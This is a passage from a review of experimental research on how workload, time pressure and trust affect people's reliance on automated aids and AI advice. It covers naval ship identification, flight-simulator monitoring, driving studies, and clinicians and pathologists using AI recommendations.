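The aid became less accurate as the number of ships grew. By the end of a trial, it highlighted the right ship 89% of the time with 5 ships but only 62% with 20. People therefore used it slightly more when it was less accurate. They were not necessarily wrong to do so, because their own performance also fell.

The third experiment used a wider range of ship numbers, and the effect was much larger. The 86 participants who remained after exclusions turned the aid on in 45% of trials with 2 ships, 78% with 15 and 83% with 28. Forty-one of them made their choices with 2 ships first and then with 15. Their average trust hardly changed, from 3.20 to 3.21, but their self-confidence fell from 3.31 to 2.43. This experiment is closer to a demand shift than Daly's because the same people faced both levels of demand, and it shows use rising without a rise in trust.

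Patton's experiment also helps to decide between the models, because it suggests that trust and self-confidence alone don't fully explain use of the aid. Lee and Moray's comparison of trust with self-confidence can account for part of the rise in use, since self-confidence dropped when the task got harder. But the number of ships still predicted use after Patton controlled for self-confidence, trust, perceived difficulty and perceived workload. By her rough estimates, the direct effect of going from 2 ships to 15 was to double the odds of turning the aid on, while the drop in self-confidence multiplied them by about 1.5.

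The remaining participants started with 28 ships before moving to 15. Patton tested whether 15 ships would seem easier after 28 than after 2, and found that they did not. With 15 ships, people who had started with 28 used the aid 80% of the time, compared with 73% for people who had started with 2. Gao and Lee's model would predict a difference in this direction if operators tend to stay in the mode they were using. However, the difference was not statistically significant, so it may be due to chance.

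### How closely trust and use go together

If demand can change use on its own, measures of trust should often predict use poorly. Patton also reviewed published studies that had measured both and found an average correlation of 0.15, with individual correlations ranging from −0.23 to 0.71. Elsewhere in the dissertation, she gives the average as 0.13 or 0.11. At a correlation of 0.15, trust accounts for about 2% of the variance in use.

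The average warrants some caution because five of the correlations, covering about half of the participants, come from a single paper by Chien and colleagues. The review also mixes several behaviours, including following an alarm, doing nothing when no alarm sounds, and switching a system on.

In their journal review *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) also concluded that people who trust automation more do not necessarily depend on it more. In the experiments they reviewed that varied the automation's reliability, higher reliability raised trust ratings about twice as fast as it raised use. A company that improves its route planner may therefore see a clear rise in trust ratings but a much smaller rise in use.

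Changing someone's trust may still change how much they use autonomy, even when the correlation between trust and use across people is low. If every operator in a company had nearly the same opinion of the planner, trust would explain little of the difference in their use, even if all of them would stop using the planner after a bad crash. In Daly's experiment, the correlation between trust and use was 0.68, far above Patton's average. Much of that came from the briefing, which lowered both in half of the participants. Among people with the same briefing and the same load, his figures imply a correlation of about 0.44. This is still well above 0.15, perhaps partly because his trust items asked about willingness to accept advice.

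Several other studies that Patton cites found that trust partly explains the link between an aid's reliability and how much people use it. So trust affects behaviour, but an operator's score on a trust questionnaire is a poor predictor of whether she will use a system more or less than her colleagues do.

Patton hoped to find out whether workload changes the relationship between trust and use, but could find only four suitable studies. In one of them the harder condition had not actually been harder, so she dropped it. The other three disagreed:

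- Chien and colleagues found more trust under high load, and people followed the automation's alerts more often. But they were most willing to rely on its silence when the load was low.
- Zhang and Yang found no effect of load on trust or reliance, although people looked at the automated task less when they were busy.
- Karpinsky and colleagues also found that busy people looked at the automated task less, but their trust fell.

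The three studies found different patterns, so they cannot settle the question. In both studies that tracked where people looked, however, people looked at the automation less, whatever happened to their trust.

### Results that do not fit

In some experiments, changes in workload also changed trust, which the discussion so far has treated as unaffected. In *Differences in trust between human and automated decision aids*, Carl Pearson and colleagues (2016) had 126 people choose the safest route for a military convoy, with conflicting advice from an automated tool and from a person. Trust in the automated tool decreased as workload increased. Sato, Yamani and colleagues (2020) found the opposite in *Automation trust increases under high-workload multitasking scenarios involving risk*.

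Both results complicate the simple version of demand-driven reliance. If heavy demand raises trust, part of any rise in use may come from trust. If it lowers trust, people might use the automation less just when they are busiest. The results may differ partly because Pearson's participants also had a human adviser, so they could distrust the tool without having to do everything alone, while Daly's participants had no such alternative.

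A study of baggage screening seems to count more directly against the idea that people use automation to save effort. Drzakowski (2005), in *The Effects of Person and Machine Characteristics on Operator Use and Monitoring*, had 253 undergraduates look for guns and knives in X-ray images of luggage. They could ask an "automatic weapons detector" for a recommendation. It was right 85% of the time for some participants and only 65% for others, with frequent breakdowns. So few people chose to use it that Drzakowski made it compulsory for about half the participants, which left 129 with a free choice.

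Among those 129, people who trusted the detector more used it more. People who said they wanted to reduce their mental effort did not use it significantly more than others (a correlation of 0.11). Self-confidence did not predict use either, which conflicts with Lee and Moray's account and Patton's results. The best predictor was how much people liked the detector (a correlation of 0.61). Once Drzakowski took liking into account, trust no longer predicted use. However, participants rated their liking after the task, so using the detector may have led some to like it.

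Drzakowski's explanation for why effort had no effect is convincing. Participants had only one task, in a quiet laboratory. The detector took five seconds to scan a bag, and the image stayed on the screen during the scan. People had little to do in that time except look for weapons themselves, and they still had to make the final decision. People who used the detector more did not report less mental effort, so someone who wanted an easier time had no reason to turn it on.

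The study also did not vary demand. It measured how much people wanted to reduce their effort. The drone operator may enjoy hard work and still accept routes without opening them when she has more to do than she can manage.

### The "concrete life preserver"

In most of these experiments the aid was reasonably good. Reliance under load is more worrying when the aid makes performance worse. In *The benefits of imperfect diagnostic automation* (2007), Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon pooled earlier experiments on systems that diagnose problems for an operator, and estimated that an aid that is right less than about 70% of the time is generally worse than no aid. People who were busy with other tasks still depended on such aids, which Wickens and Dixon compared to clinging to a "concrete life preserver".

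Operators turn to an aid because they are overloaded, and a usage log looks the same whether the aid helps or harms them. To show that an aid is harmful, an experimenter has to compare how well people perform with and without it at the same level of demand.

None of the experiments in this section clearly found a concrete one. In Patton's second experiment, people did better with the aid than without it, and its benefit did not shrink significantly as the number of ships grew, even though the aid was right only 62% of the time with 20 ships. This also shows that 70% is an average, not a fixed limit. A fairly poor aid can still help people who do a task very badly by hand. Ranes and colleagues likewise found that the aviators' scores rose by about one point for every extra 10% of the time the automation was on.

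Autonomy can also affect performance on tasks other than the one it aids. A planner that makes the drone operator's routes slightly worse is harmful if judged on routing alone, but it may help her overall if it frees her to look after the other aircraft. An experiment with a single task cannot detect this benefit, because participants have no other task on which to spend the time they save.

### What could reconcile the results

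The experiments differ in what they did to demand, and in how much the aid could do about it.

| Experiment | Change in demand | What the aid spared people | Effect on use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daly | 2.5 times as many aircraft | Planning and clicking | Large rise among distrustful people, none among trusting ones |
| Patton, first | Harder letters in a separate task | Watching for a full truck | None |
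| Patton, second | From 5 ships to 20 | Some of the search | Small rise |
| Patton, third | From 2 ships to 15, and then 28 | Some of the search | Large rise to 15 ships, little more at 28 |
| Ranes and colleagues | Different order of easy and hard segments | Most of the automated task | None, but busier aviators followed more prompts |
| Drzakowski | None | Very little | Wish to save effort made no difference |

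Use of the aid rose most clearly when the task it helped with became much more demanding. It did not rise when the increase in demand was small, when the increase was in a different task, or when the aid saved no effort. Patton thinks her first experiment differed from the others because the added demand was in a different task, and people may not have connected the harder barcode task with their need for help with the trucks. But demand from a separate task can also increase use, as when a drone operator accepts routes because she is busy with the radio. Whether people respond this way may depend on whether they notice that the other task is interfering with the one the aid helps with.

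Workload also has less effect on people who already use the aid heavily. In Patton's third experiment, use rose by 33 percentage points when the number of ships increased from 2 to 15, but by only 5 when it increased from 15 to 28. Similarly, Daly's trusting participants already accepted 82% of the advice under light load, which left little room for an increase. The S-shaped curve from the models of trust and self-confidence is also steep in the middle and nearly flat near the top, so the same change in input has much less effect on heavy users. A designer who tests a system only on people who already use it most of the time will probably conclude that workload does not affect use.

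The conflicting results on trust may have a similar explanation. In Daly's experiment, the briefing about the attack cut acceptance by 41 percentage points under light load and by 22 under heavy load, so trust still mattered to the busy participants, but only about half as much. If that is typical, trust should predict use when people have time to act on their opinions and when those opinions differ widely. Trust did predict use among Drzakowski's baggage screeners, who had one task and two versions of the detector, one much worse than the other. It did not predict use among the Army aviators, who had four tasks at once and a system that was always at least 70% accurate.

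This explanation fits the results, but it could only have been put together after seeing them, and it relies heavily on 40 people in one experiment. A proper test would give the same people light and heavy loads, with a good and a bad version of the aid that both make real errors. It would also record whether people looked at the advice before accepting it, and their score on the whole job. If the explanation is right, people should use the good version much more than the bad one when they have time, and the gap should shrink when they are busy. If the gap stays the same, load increases use by the same amount whatever people think of the system, and Daly's trusting participants showed no increase only because they were already using the agent almost as much as they could.

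## Experiments on checking, and on conditions that change mid-task

Acceptance rates do not show whether people checked the advice before accepting it. To study checking, experimenters have to let the automation make mistakes and count how many of them people catch, or track where people look. Many use flight simulations in which one person does several jobs on one screen, such as keeping a drifting marker on target with a joystick, managing fuel, and watching gauges for faults. Automation usually helps with the gauges, and experimenters measure how closely the person still watches them.

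### Missed failures when there is other work to do

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people work on such a simulation for four 30-minute sessions. The participants did the tracking and fuel management by hand while an automated routine looked for malfunctions, and they were supposed to notice any it missed. The share of malfunctions that the routine caught stayed constant for some participants, at either a low or a high level, and alternated between low and high every 10 minutes for the others.

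After about 20 minutes, people using a routine with constant reliability were much worse at detecting its failures than people using one whose reliability alternated. When watching for malfunctions was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the routine's reliability varied.

Researchers call this decline in monitoring "complacency", but a careless attitude alone can't easily explain it, because people watched the routine well when they had nothing else to do. Workload alone can't explain it either, because people with the alternating routine had the same tracking and fuel tasks and still caught more failures. Poor monitoring seems to have required both competing tasks and automation that behaved consistently enough to leave alone.

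A missed failure isn't necessarily over-reliance, because a detection rate does not show whether looking more often would have improved the overall result.

In a later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it. They also found that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias, in which people follow a decision aid's wrong advice or overlook a problem because the aid did not flag it. This bias affects teams as well as individuals. They argue that attention plays a central role in both problems. If so, reminding the drone operator to be vigilant will probably do little good while five other aircraft need her attention.

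In *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, Farrell and Lewandowsky argued that people learn not to respond to a task while automation is handling it, and that in complex settings they have to divide their learning among several tasks. On this account, monitoring could get worse without any increase in trust.

The 1993 experiment compared monitoring with and without other tasks. *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019) tested the same people under low and high workload. Its 96 participants each supervised three automated displays that were 70%, 85% and 95% reliable. They were worse at detecting automation failures when workload was high. They also overlooked about 2.5 times as many automation misses as false alarms. This makes sense because a false alarm draws attention, whereas a miss gives people nothing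 to react to. A bad route that the planner presents as normal is more like a miss.

Participants detected failures about equally well on all three displays, and eye tracking showed that they looked at each about equally. Someone who checked where errors were most likely would have looked most at the 70% display. An operator who is short of time may therefore fail to drop the least useful checks first.

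Reliability did affect monitoring in *Effects Of Automation Reliability And Trust On System Monitoring Performance* (2018). People monitored worse when the automation was 90% reliable than when it was 50% reliable, while trust appeared to have little effect. The reliability result may differ from the previous study's because it is easier to adjust to one system than to keep track of three at once.

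### What busy people look at, and what they then think of the system

People can miss a failure because they did not look, or because they looked and did not notice it. *Automation trust and attention allocation in multitasking workspace* (2018), by Karpinsky and colleagues, used eye tracking to record where participants looked. Participants did an easy or a hard tracking task while an imperfect warning system helped them monitor gauges. When the tracking task was hard, they looked at the gauges less and trusted the warning system less.

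The warning system was 70% reliable in both conditions, so a difference in reliability can't explain the drop in trust. Sato, Yamani and colleagues (2020), who repeated the experiment with some changes, report that people gave lower trust ratings for how well the system performed and for how it worked, but not for why its designers had built it.

It is unclear whether people first trusted the system less or first looked at it less. In Karpinsky's first experiment, a statistical analysis was consistent with load lowering trust, and lower trust then making people look less. The second experiment did not reproduce this result. The opposite order is also plausible. Busy people may look less, form a less accurate picture of what the system is doing, and so trust it less. This explanation also doesn't require distrust to reduce checking, when one would normally expect distrust to increase it.

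Checking can also fall without any change in trust, as it did in Zhang and Yang's 2017 experiment and as the drone case assumes.

Sato and colleagues suspected that Karpinsky's participants had neglected the gauges because doing poorly had no consequences. They gave 40 people an easy and a hard version of the tracking task, again with a 70% reliable warning system. They told half the participants that they would have to repeat the experiment if they performed poorly, but never carried out the threat. The table shows average ratings of the system's performance.

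| Group | Trust under low load | Trust under high load |
|---|---|---|
| No threat of repeating | 46.3 | 42.8 |
| Threat of repeating | 45.2 | 48.5 |

The paper's title says that trust increases under high workload when there is risk, but the evidence for this is fairly weak. The data favored, by about 4.6 to 1, a difference between the two groups in how load affected trust, but they favored a rise within the threatened group alone by only 1.9 to 1. Participants also rated the workload of the two versions of the task about the same, with averages of 49.8 for the easy version and 51.7 for the hard one on a scale from 6 to 126. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about trust under a heavy workload, and its conflict with Karpinsky's result is less serious than it looks.

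Instructions about priorities may also affect trust. In *Exploring the Effects of Task Priority on Attention Allocation and Trust* (2020), Sato told some participants to put tracking first and others to do equally well on all tasks. A harder tracking task lowered trust in the system's performance only in the second group. Perhaps participants who were allowed to neglect the gauges did not blame the automation for the resulting problems.

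### Do busy operators stop learning about the system?

An operator who looks at the automation less also gets less evidence about how reliable it is. In *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024) examined how people use this evidence by reanalysing three experiments in which students classified ships with the help of an automated adviser. After each ship, the students saw whether the adviser had been right and estimated the chance that it would be right next time. The adviser's reliability changed without warning during most versions of the task.

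The analysis covered 240 students and compared several models of learning. The most successful overall was based on a simple rule:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 if the adviser was right and 0 if it was wrong, and α sets how fast the person learns. In the best model, a person keeps two estimates, one that changes slowly and one that changes quickly. She normally uses the slow one, but switches to the fast one when the two differ by more than a threshold, because a gap that large suggests that something has changed.

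Suppose the drone operator believes her planner is right 70% of the time, and her learning follows values close to those Strickland and colleagues estimated in one of the experiments (α = 0.03 for slow learning, α = 0.35 for fast learning and a threshold of 0.31). She opens a route and finds that it is bad. Her slow estimate falls to 68% and her fast one to 46%. The gap between them is still below the threshold, so her working estimate barely changes. If the next route is also bad, the estimates fall to 66% and 30%, the gap passes the threshold, and her working estimate drops to 30%.

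Each of these steps requires her to find out whether a route was good. If she accepts both routes without opening them and nothing goes visibly wrong, her estimate stays at 70%.

Strickland and colleagues suggest that operators may do something like this deliberately, relying on their earlier judgement during busy periods and in effect pausing their learning because the information isn't worth the time it takes to get. Gao and Lee's model instead assumes that beliefs about unseen automation drift back towards where they started. An operator who has learned from experience that a planner is worse than she first thought would keep that lesson through a busy month if her learning paused, but would gradually lose it if her beliefs drifted.

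Strickland and colleagues did not test the proposal. Their participants had only one task and received feedback after every decision, so they had no reason to stop paying attention. The researchers left the effect of workload to future research. To test the proposal directly, researchers would change an adviser's reliability without warning, under light and heavy workloads, and ask people for their estimates throughout.

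The eye-tracking studies offer some indirect evidence that learning pauses, since they show that busy people look at automation less. Zhang and Yang's finding that trust did not change also fits this idea. Karpinsky's finding that trust fell fits less well, although people who were new to the warning system may have had no settled opinion to rely on.

Some people also learn little even when they have time. Strickland and colleagues could identify a clear best model for 83% of the students. In a condition where reliability temporarily dropped from 90% to 70%, a model with no learning fit 47% of these students best. Some of them may not have been trying, but an operator could easily miss a change of this size in a real system.

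### When reliability rises or falls during use

Experiments that change reliability during a session also show how much trust and reliance can differ. In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues gave people automated advice as they judged which of two colours dominated an image, across 300 trials. When the advice went from 100% to 50% reliable, trust started high and fell. Trust also fell when reliability rose from 50% to 100%. It rose only in a second experiment, where reliability started at 70% and increased to 100%.

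The researchers concluded that trust is hard to recover once people have used a poor system, and that designers should not give users a system until it is reliable enough. This recommendation is sensible but less helpful when demand forces people to use the system. The group whose advice improved from 50% also performed better, which suggests that they were using the advice more effectively while trusting it less.

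Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) followed this up in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* by measuring use directly. They analysed data from 80 online participants. For half of them, the reliability of the automation's advice rose from 50% to 100%, and for the other half it fell from 100% to 50%, changing by 10 points every 50 trials. Participants gave their own answer, then saw the advice and could change their minds. The researchers measured dependence as how often participants switched to the automation's answer when it disagreed with theirs, and asked about trust every 10 trials.

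Trust did not change significantly in either group. Dependence tended to rise in the group with improving advice and fall in the other. The two trends differed significantly from each other, although neither was significant by itself. Holland and colleagues take this as evidence that dependence can change independently of trust.

But people may have followed better advice more often without noticing that it was better. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and someone's own answers are right 70% of the time, with errors unrelated to the automation's. When she and the automation disagree, she is wrong 30% of the time if its advice is 50% reliable, and every time if it is 100% reliable. People are probably less sure of their wrong answers than of their right ones, so they would accept the advice in a larger share of disagreements as it improved, even if they did not think it had become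 more reliable. Holland and colleagues did not separate this effect from learning.

### After-effects of a busy period

In these experiments, the automation changed while the task stayed much the same. Research on workload transitions varies the task instead, and one of its main questions is whether a busy period still affects people after it ends, an effect called hysteresis.

Kim, House and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Correlates of Workload Transition in Multitasking*, had 20 people do four flight-like tasks at once. Demand was low, then high, then low again, for four minutes each, and the sequence repeated four times. Warning lights, for example, changed about 15 to 18 times a minute in the high-demand phase and about 4 to 7 times a minute in the low-demand phases.

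| Measure | First low phase | High phase | Second low phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response time when monitoring (seconds) | 1.69, then 1.85 | 1.85, then 1.98 | 1.38, then 1.51 |
| Rated workload (1 to 7) | 3.1, then 3.3 | 5.3, then 6.1 | 2.9, then 2.7 |

Each cell shows the averages for the first and last two minutes of a phase. After the busy phase, people responded faster to lights and gauges than before it, and rated the same tasks as slightly less demanding. Their tracking accuracy was about the same before and after.

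Kim and colleagues attribute the faster responses to the preceding high demand, citing brain recordings that suggest people were still in a more active state. Practice could also explain part of the improvement. Participants were new to the simulation, with about 15 minutes of training on the monitoring and communication tasks, and they had more practice by the second low-demand phase than in the first. A comparison group that worked under low demand throughout would have helped separate the two explanations.

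Earlier studies disagree on the after-effects of a change in demand. Kim and colleagues cite one in which performance improved after a change from high to low demand but not after the reverse. They also cite a driving simulation in which people still felt a heavier workload after the demanding part had ended.

These results do not show whether people keep relying on automation out of habit after a busy period, as the threshold in Gao and Lee's model implies, because Kim's participants had no automated aid to rely on. If anything, their faster responses suggest that an operator might monitor well just after a rush. But she could respond quickly to a warning light and still not choose to open a route that looks normal.

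### Taking over after the automation fails

Checking is useful only if the operator can then step in. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, studied this with 204 students in a simulated air traffic control task. For half of them, the automation resolved conflicts between aircraft by itself, while for the other half it only highlighted pairs of aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the student decided what to do. Both versions failed on six of the 30 conflicts, which the students had to notice and resolve by hand.

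Students whose automation normally resolved conflicts itself took about 12 seconds longer than other students to deal with its failures, though they resolved about as many. The delay could matter in drone work, where operators are less involved in the task when a planner files routes automatically than when it only suggests them.

Every three minutes, the students also rated their workload, fatigue and trust from 1 to 10, so Griffiths and colleagues could compare each student with herself at different times. When a student's workload was one point above her own average, her odds of resolving the next failure fell by a factor of 1.75. Someone who normally resolved 80% of failures would then resolve about 70%. A one-point rise in fatigue reduced the odds by a factor of 1.4.

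A one-point rise in trust had the opposite effect, multiplying the odds of catching a failure by 1.36. This goes against the usual worry that trust makes people complacent. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that higher trust may have reflected a better sense of what the automation would do, including when it would fail.

In an earlier experiment by the same group, however, with 102 students and the more autonomous version, higher trust slowed people down and workload had no effect. The new study reproduced neither result, but its students also reported more workload and fatigue, which may have made an effect of workload easier to detect. The researchers also relied on students' reports of workload rather than varying it themselves, so a student who was already losing track of the aircraft might both feel busier and miss the next conflict.

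### Higher stakes on the road

*How Can I Trust You?*, a 2025 driving-simulator study, provides the most complete set of measurements. Forty people used an automated car in which they could watch videos but were expected to remain responsible for safety. They first drove in sunshine. On the second drive, it rained heavily, the car swerved slightly towards the lane marking four times, and participants believed half their payment depended on how well they drove.

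| Measure | Low-risk drive | High-risk drive |
|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 7) | 5.72 | 3.77 |
| Times the driver took over | 1.32 | 3.32 |
| Share of time looking at the video | 42% | 27% |

Drivers trusted the car less, took control more often and watched the road more, as the usual theory predicts. They were free to act on their distrust because their only competing activity was a video that they could ignore without consequence. The drone operator, by contrast, must also attend to other aircraft.

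It is also hard to say how much of the change came from risk. The swerves gave drivers direct evidence that the car was performing worse, so trust might have fallen in good weather too. Everyone also did the low-risk drive first. The researchers argue that this order should have worked against their findings, because people tend to trust automation more as they use it, but the order still mixes the effect of risk with that of experience.

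On a third drive, the car twice swerved strongly into the next lane for about 20 seconds. Trust fell by roughly a third after the first failure, whether it came early or late in the drive. Among drivers who had the early failures, trust then recovered gradually. Monitoring rose after the failure and fell again, but without the same gradual pattern. The researchers could not tell whether this contrast reflected a real difference between attitude and behaviour.

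Traffic is a closer proxy for workload than rain is. *The Impact of Trust in Automation on Safety Outcomes* (Correa-Jullian, Han and colleagues, 2026) analysed data from 50 people who each drove in light and heavy traffic, with and without a warning when the automated car followed another vehicle too closely. With warnings, average trust on a seven-point scale was 4.96 in light traffic and 4.35 in heavy traffic. Without warnings, it was 3.89 in both. The paper does not analyse how often or how quickly people took over driving, so it does not show whether the drop in trust in heavy traffic changed their behaviour.

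### The missing experiment

Few studies measure trust, checking and reliance in the same people while task demand changes. The closest studies each lack something needed to test whether demand drives reliance.

| Study | What changed for the same people | Trust measured | Checking measured | Freedom to stop using the automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sato and colleagues | Tracking difficulty, though it did not feel harder | Yes | Yes, by eye tracking | No |
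| Kim and colleagues | Number of events, from low to high to low | No | No automation to check | No automation to use |
| Holland and colleagues | Reliability of the advice | Yes | No | Yes, on every trial |
| Griffiths and colleagues | Workload as people felt it | Yes | Indirectly, by failures caught | No |
| *How Can I Trust You?* | Risk, together with how well the car drove | Yes | Yes, by eye tracking | Yes |

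Daly's experiment did not fill the gap either, so the case that higher demand causes over-reliance combines findings from separate groups. When they were busy, some groups accepted more advice from a system they distrusted, and others watched automation less. It is reasonable to expect the same operator to do both, but these experiments do not show how often the two changes occur together, how quickly they follow a rise in demand, or whether operators resume checking when demand falls.

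## Experiments on AI advice under time pressure

Experiments with AI advice avoid some of these gaps. Participants get advice one case at a time, and researchers know which advice is wrong and can raise task demand by adding a time limit. Time pressure is a narrower kind of demand than supervising six drones, because participants usually have no second task, but the experiments still show what people do with advice when they have less time to question it.

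### What a rise in agreement can hide

Suppose a route planner sends a drone operator 100 routes on a quiet day, 80 good and 20 bad. She accepts 75 of them, 70 good and 5 bad. On a busy day with the same mix, she accepts 85, and the usage log doesn't show whether the extra 10 are good or bad. If they are all bad, she is accepting three times as many bad routes as before, but if they are all good, she is making better use of the planner.

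She may also still accept 75 of every 100 routes, but decide faster. A log of accepted routes per hour would then show a rise, even though she is no more willing to follow the planner. To tell these three effects apart, researchers need to measure how often people accept right advice, how often they accept wrong advice, and how long they take to decide.

People who agree with wrong advice may not have been influenced by it. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 35 trauma clinicians whether injured patients in simulated cases needed a blood transfusion or neurosurgery. The clinicians listened to an approximately 90-second report and had 30 more seconds to answer. A simulated AI gave its recommendation at the end of the report, and a quarter of its recommendations were wrong.

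In about a third of these decisions, the clinicians had answered and moved on before the recommendation appeared. They saw a wrong recommendation 71 times, and their final answer matched it 34 times (48%). In 26 of those 34 decisions, they had already chosen the wrong answer before the AI gave it, so at most 8 errors could have come from the advice. All the clinicians worked under a time limit, so the study does not show whether the limit made any difference.

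*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* allows a similar comparison. When the AI was wrong, physicians gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations where they could see its suggestion, and in 19 of 47 where it ran in the background and they could not see it. The difference was not statistically significant.

### Wrong advice

Research on older decision aids had produced mixed results. *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 experiment by Tatasciore and Loft in which people used automated advice to assign uncrewed vehicles to missions. Participants caught fewer errors in the advice when they had 12 seconds to decide than when they had 25. Other studies found that people relied on automation less when time was short.

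Salatino and colleagues gave 36 military cadets and officers either 15 or 4 seconds to decide whether to launch a simulated drone attack. Participants felt slightly less responsible under the shorter limit (70.8 against 73.3 on a scale from −100 to 100). Salatino and colleagues suggest this may reflect over-reliance, but do not report how often participants followed the AI.

Three other experiments allow a more direct comparison:

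- Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, had 316 people prescribe medicines to imaginary aliens by working through lists of rules. Some saw a timer that recommended 60 seconds per alien but did not cut them off.
- Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts did this alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. Each time, half of the images came with a 10-second countdown.
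- Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 485 people reasoning puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is often wrong. They could consult a chatbot if they wished. About half of them had 30 seconds per question, and the others had no limit.

| Experiment | How often the AI was wrong | Wrong advice followed, no pressure | Wrong advice followed, under pressure |
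|---|---|---|---|
| Swaroop and colleagues, advice shown first | 20% wrong, 20% second-best | 41% | 59% |
| Swaroop and colleagues, advice shown after a first answer | 20% wrong, 20% second-best | 36% | 44% |
| Rosbach and colleagues | Substantial errors on about half of the images | 7% of all estimates | 7% of all estimates |
| Shaw and Nave | About half of the questions | 75% | 72% |

Only the first row shows a clear rise. That row also includes second-best medicines, which treated the alien but addressed fewer of its symptoms and earned half a point. Accepting one of these to save time may be sensible, so not all of the increase is over-reliance.

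The pathologists' 7%, unlike the other figures, is the share of all estimates in which an expert was right alone but wrong after seeing a wrong AI estimate. Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum tumour content for one kind of DNA test. Experts went from right to wrong in 19 of 280 estimates with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it. With so few cases, the experiment could have missed a true rise or fall of about 4 percentage points.

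The experts did seem to give the AI more weight when they were hurried. Rosbach and colleagues calculated this as:

weight on AI = |final − first| / (|final − AI| + |final − first|)

An expert who first estimated 20%, saw an AI estimate of 40% and settled on 30% would score 10 / (10 + 10) = 0.5. The average score rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it.

This measure ignores the direction of the change. If the same expert had moved away from the AI to 10%, she would still score 0.25. Hurried estimates are probably less consistent, so the average could rise somewhat even if the AI had no more influence than before. Rosbach and colleagues also ran a regression that accounts for direction, and the weight on the AI rose from 0.41 to 0.48. This makes a real effect more likely, though still a small one.

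They also conclude that when experts went from right to wrong, time pressure made their errors worse. The final estimates in these cases were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, had reported that experts also gave the AI more weight in these cases under time pressure (0.65 against 0.58). But each average comes from only 19 estimates, which varied widely. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a difference in error of 8 points with a standard error of about 6, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

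In Shaw and Nave's experiment, people who opened the chatbot followed about three-quarters of its wrong answers even with unlimited time. They were doing little effective checking, so a time limit could not reduce it much. In the experiment with the aliens' medicines, by contrast, people could verify a recommendation by working through the rules, and many did when they had time. Consulting Shaw and Nave's chatbot also took time, which may be why people opened it slightly less often under the limit (on 50% of questions, compared with 54% without it). Similarly, Kirlik's helicopter pilots had less reason to engage an autopilot when doing so delayed urgent orders.

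Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, accuracy on questions where it was wrong fell from 20% without the time limit to 12% with it. People did not follow wrong answers more often under the limit, but they were worse at solving the puzzles themselves. On a question where no chatbot was available, accuracy fell from 47% to 33%. Looking only at accuracy when the chatbot was wrong, one could have mistaken this decline for growing over-reliance.

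### Right advice and faster answers

Shaw and Nave also found that people followed right answers 67% of the time under the time limit, compared with 80% without it. This drop was larger than the drop for wrong answers, but not significantly. Time pressure therefore does not always make people more willing to accept good advice.

Time pressure seems to have increased people's reliance on automation in Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*. The 129 participants judged whether two photographs, shown for 2, 5 or 10 seconds, were of the same person. They gave a first answer, saw the answer of a simulated face recognition system, and then gave a final answer. The system was wrong in 7.7% of trials, and the researchers told participants how accurate it was.

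The system's advice improved accuracy at all three viewing times, but it helped most when people had seen the photographs only briefly. Wrong advice lowered accuracy at all three viewing times. An earlier version of the experiment, with easier photographs, showed a similar pattern that was not statistically significant.

A larger improvement does not necessarily mean that people accepted more advice. In a task with two possible answers, suppose people switch to the system's answer in a fixed share of disagreements, whether it is right or wrong. The improvement is then:

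gain in accuracy = share of disagreements in which they switch × (system's accuracy − their own accuracy)

Suppose a person is right 80% of the time alone and switches to the system's answer in half of the cases where they disagree. A system that is right 92.3% of the time would raise her accuracy by about 6 percentage points. If a shorter viewing time lowers her accuracy alone to 65%, the gain grows to about 14 points because she makes more errors for the system to correct, even though she is no more willing to switch. To show that reliance itself has grown, researchers need to report how often people switch. They also need enough system errors to measure the harm from following wrong advice, and each person in this experiment saw only two at each viewing time.

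Swaroop and colleagues recorded both speed and accuracy. The best medicine earned 1 point, a second-best medicine 0.5, and a wrong one 0. The last column below is a rough calculation from their averages.

| Advice | Seconds per alien, without → with timer | Average score, without → with timer | Points per minute, without → with timer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86 → 44 | 0.66 → 0.51 | 0.5 → 0.7 |
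| Shown first | 76 → 41 | 0.77 → 0.74 | 0.6 → 1.1 |
| Shown after a first answer | 79 → 55 | 0.79 → 0.76 | 0.6 → 0.8 |

People who saw the advice first followed more bad advice under time pressure, but they also worked much faster, and their average score barely fell. This was good use of the AI if the aim is to treat as many aliens as possible, but it might be over-reliance if a wrong medicine could kill the patient. The scores do not show whether people relied on the AI too much, because a wrong medicine earned nothing but carried no penalty.

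The pathologists did not lose much accuracy under pressure either. Their average error rose from 13.6 to 15.3 percentage points when they worked alone, and from 11.7 to 12.2 with the AI. These increases did not differ significantly, but there is no sign that giving the AI more weight hurt their estimates overall.

### Whether the advice comes before or after a first judgement

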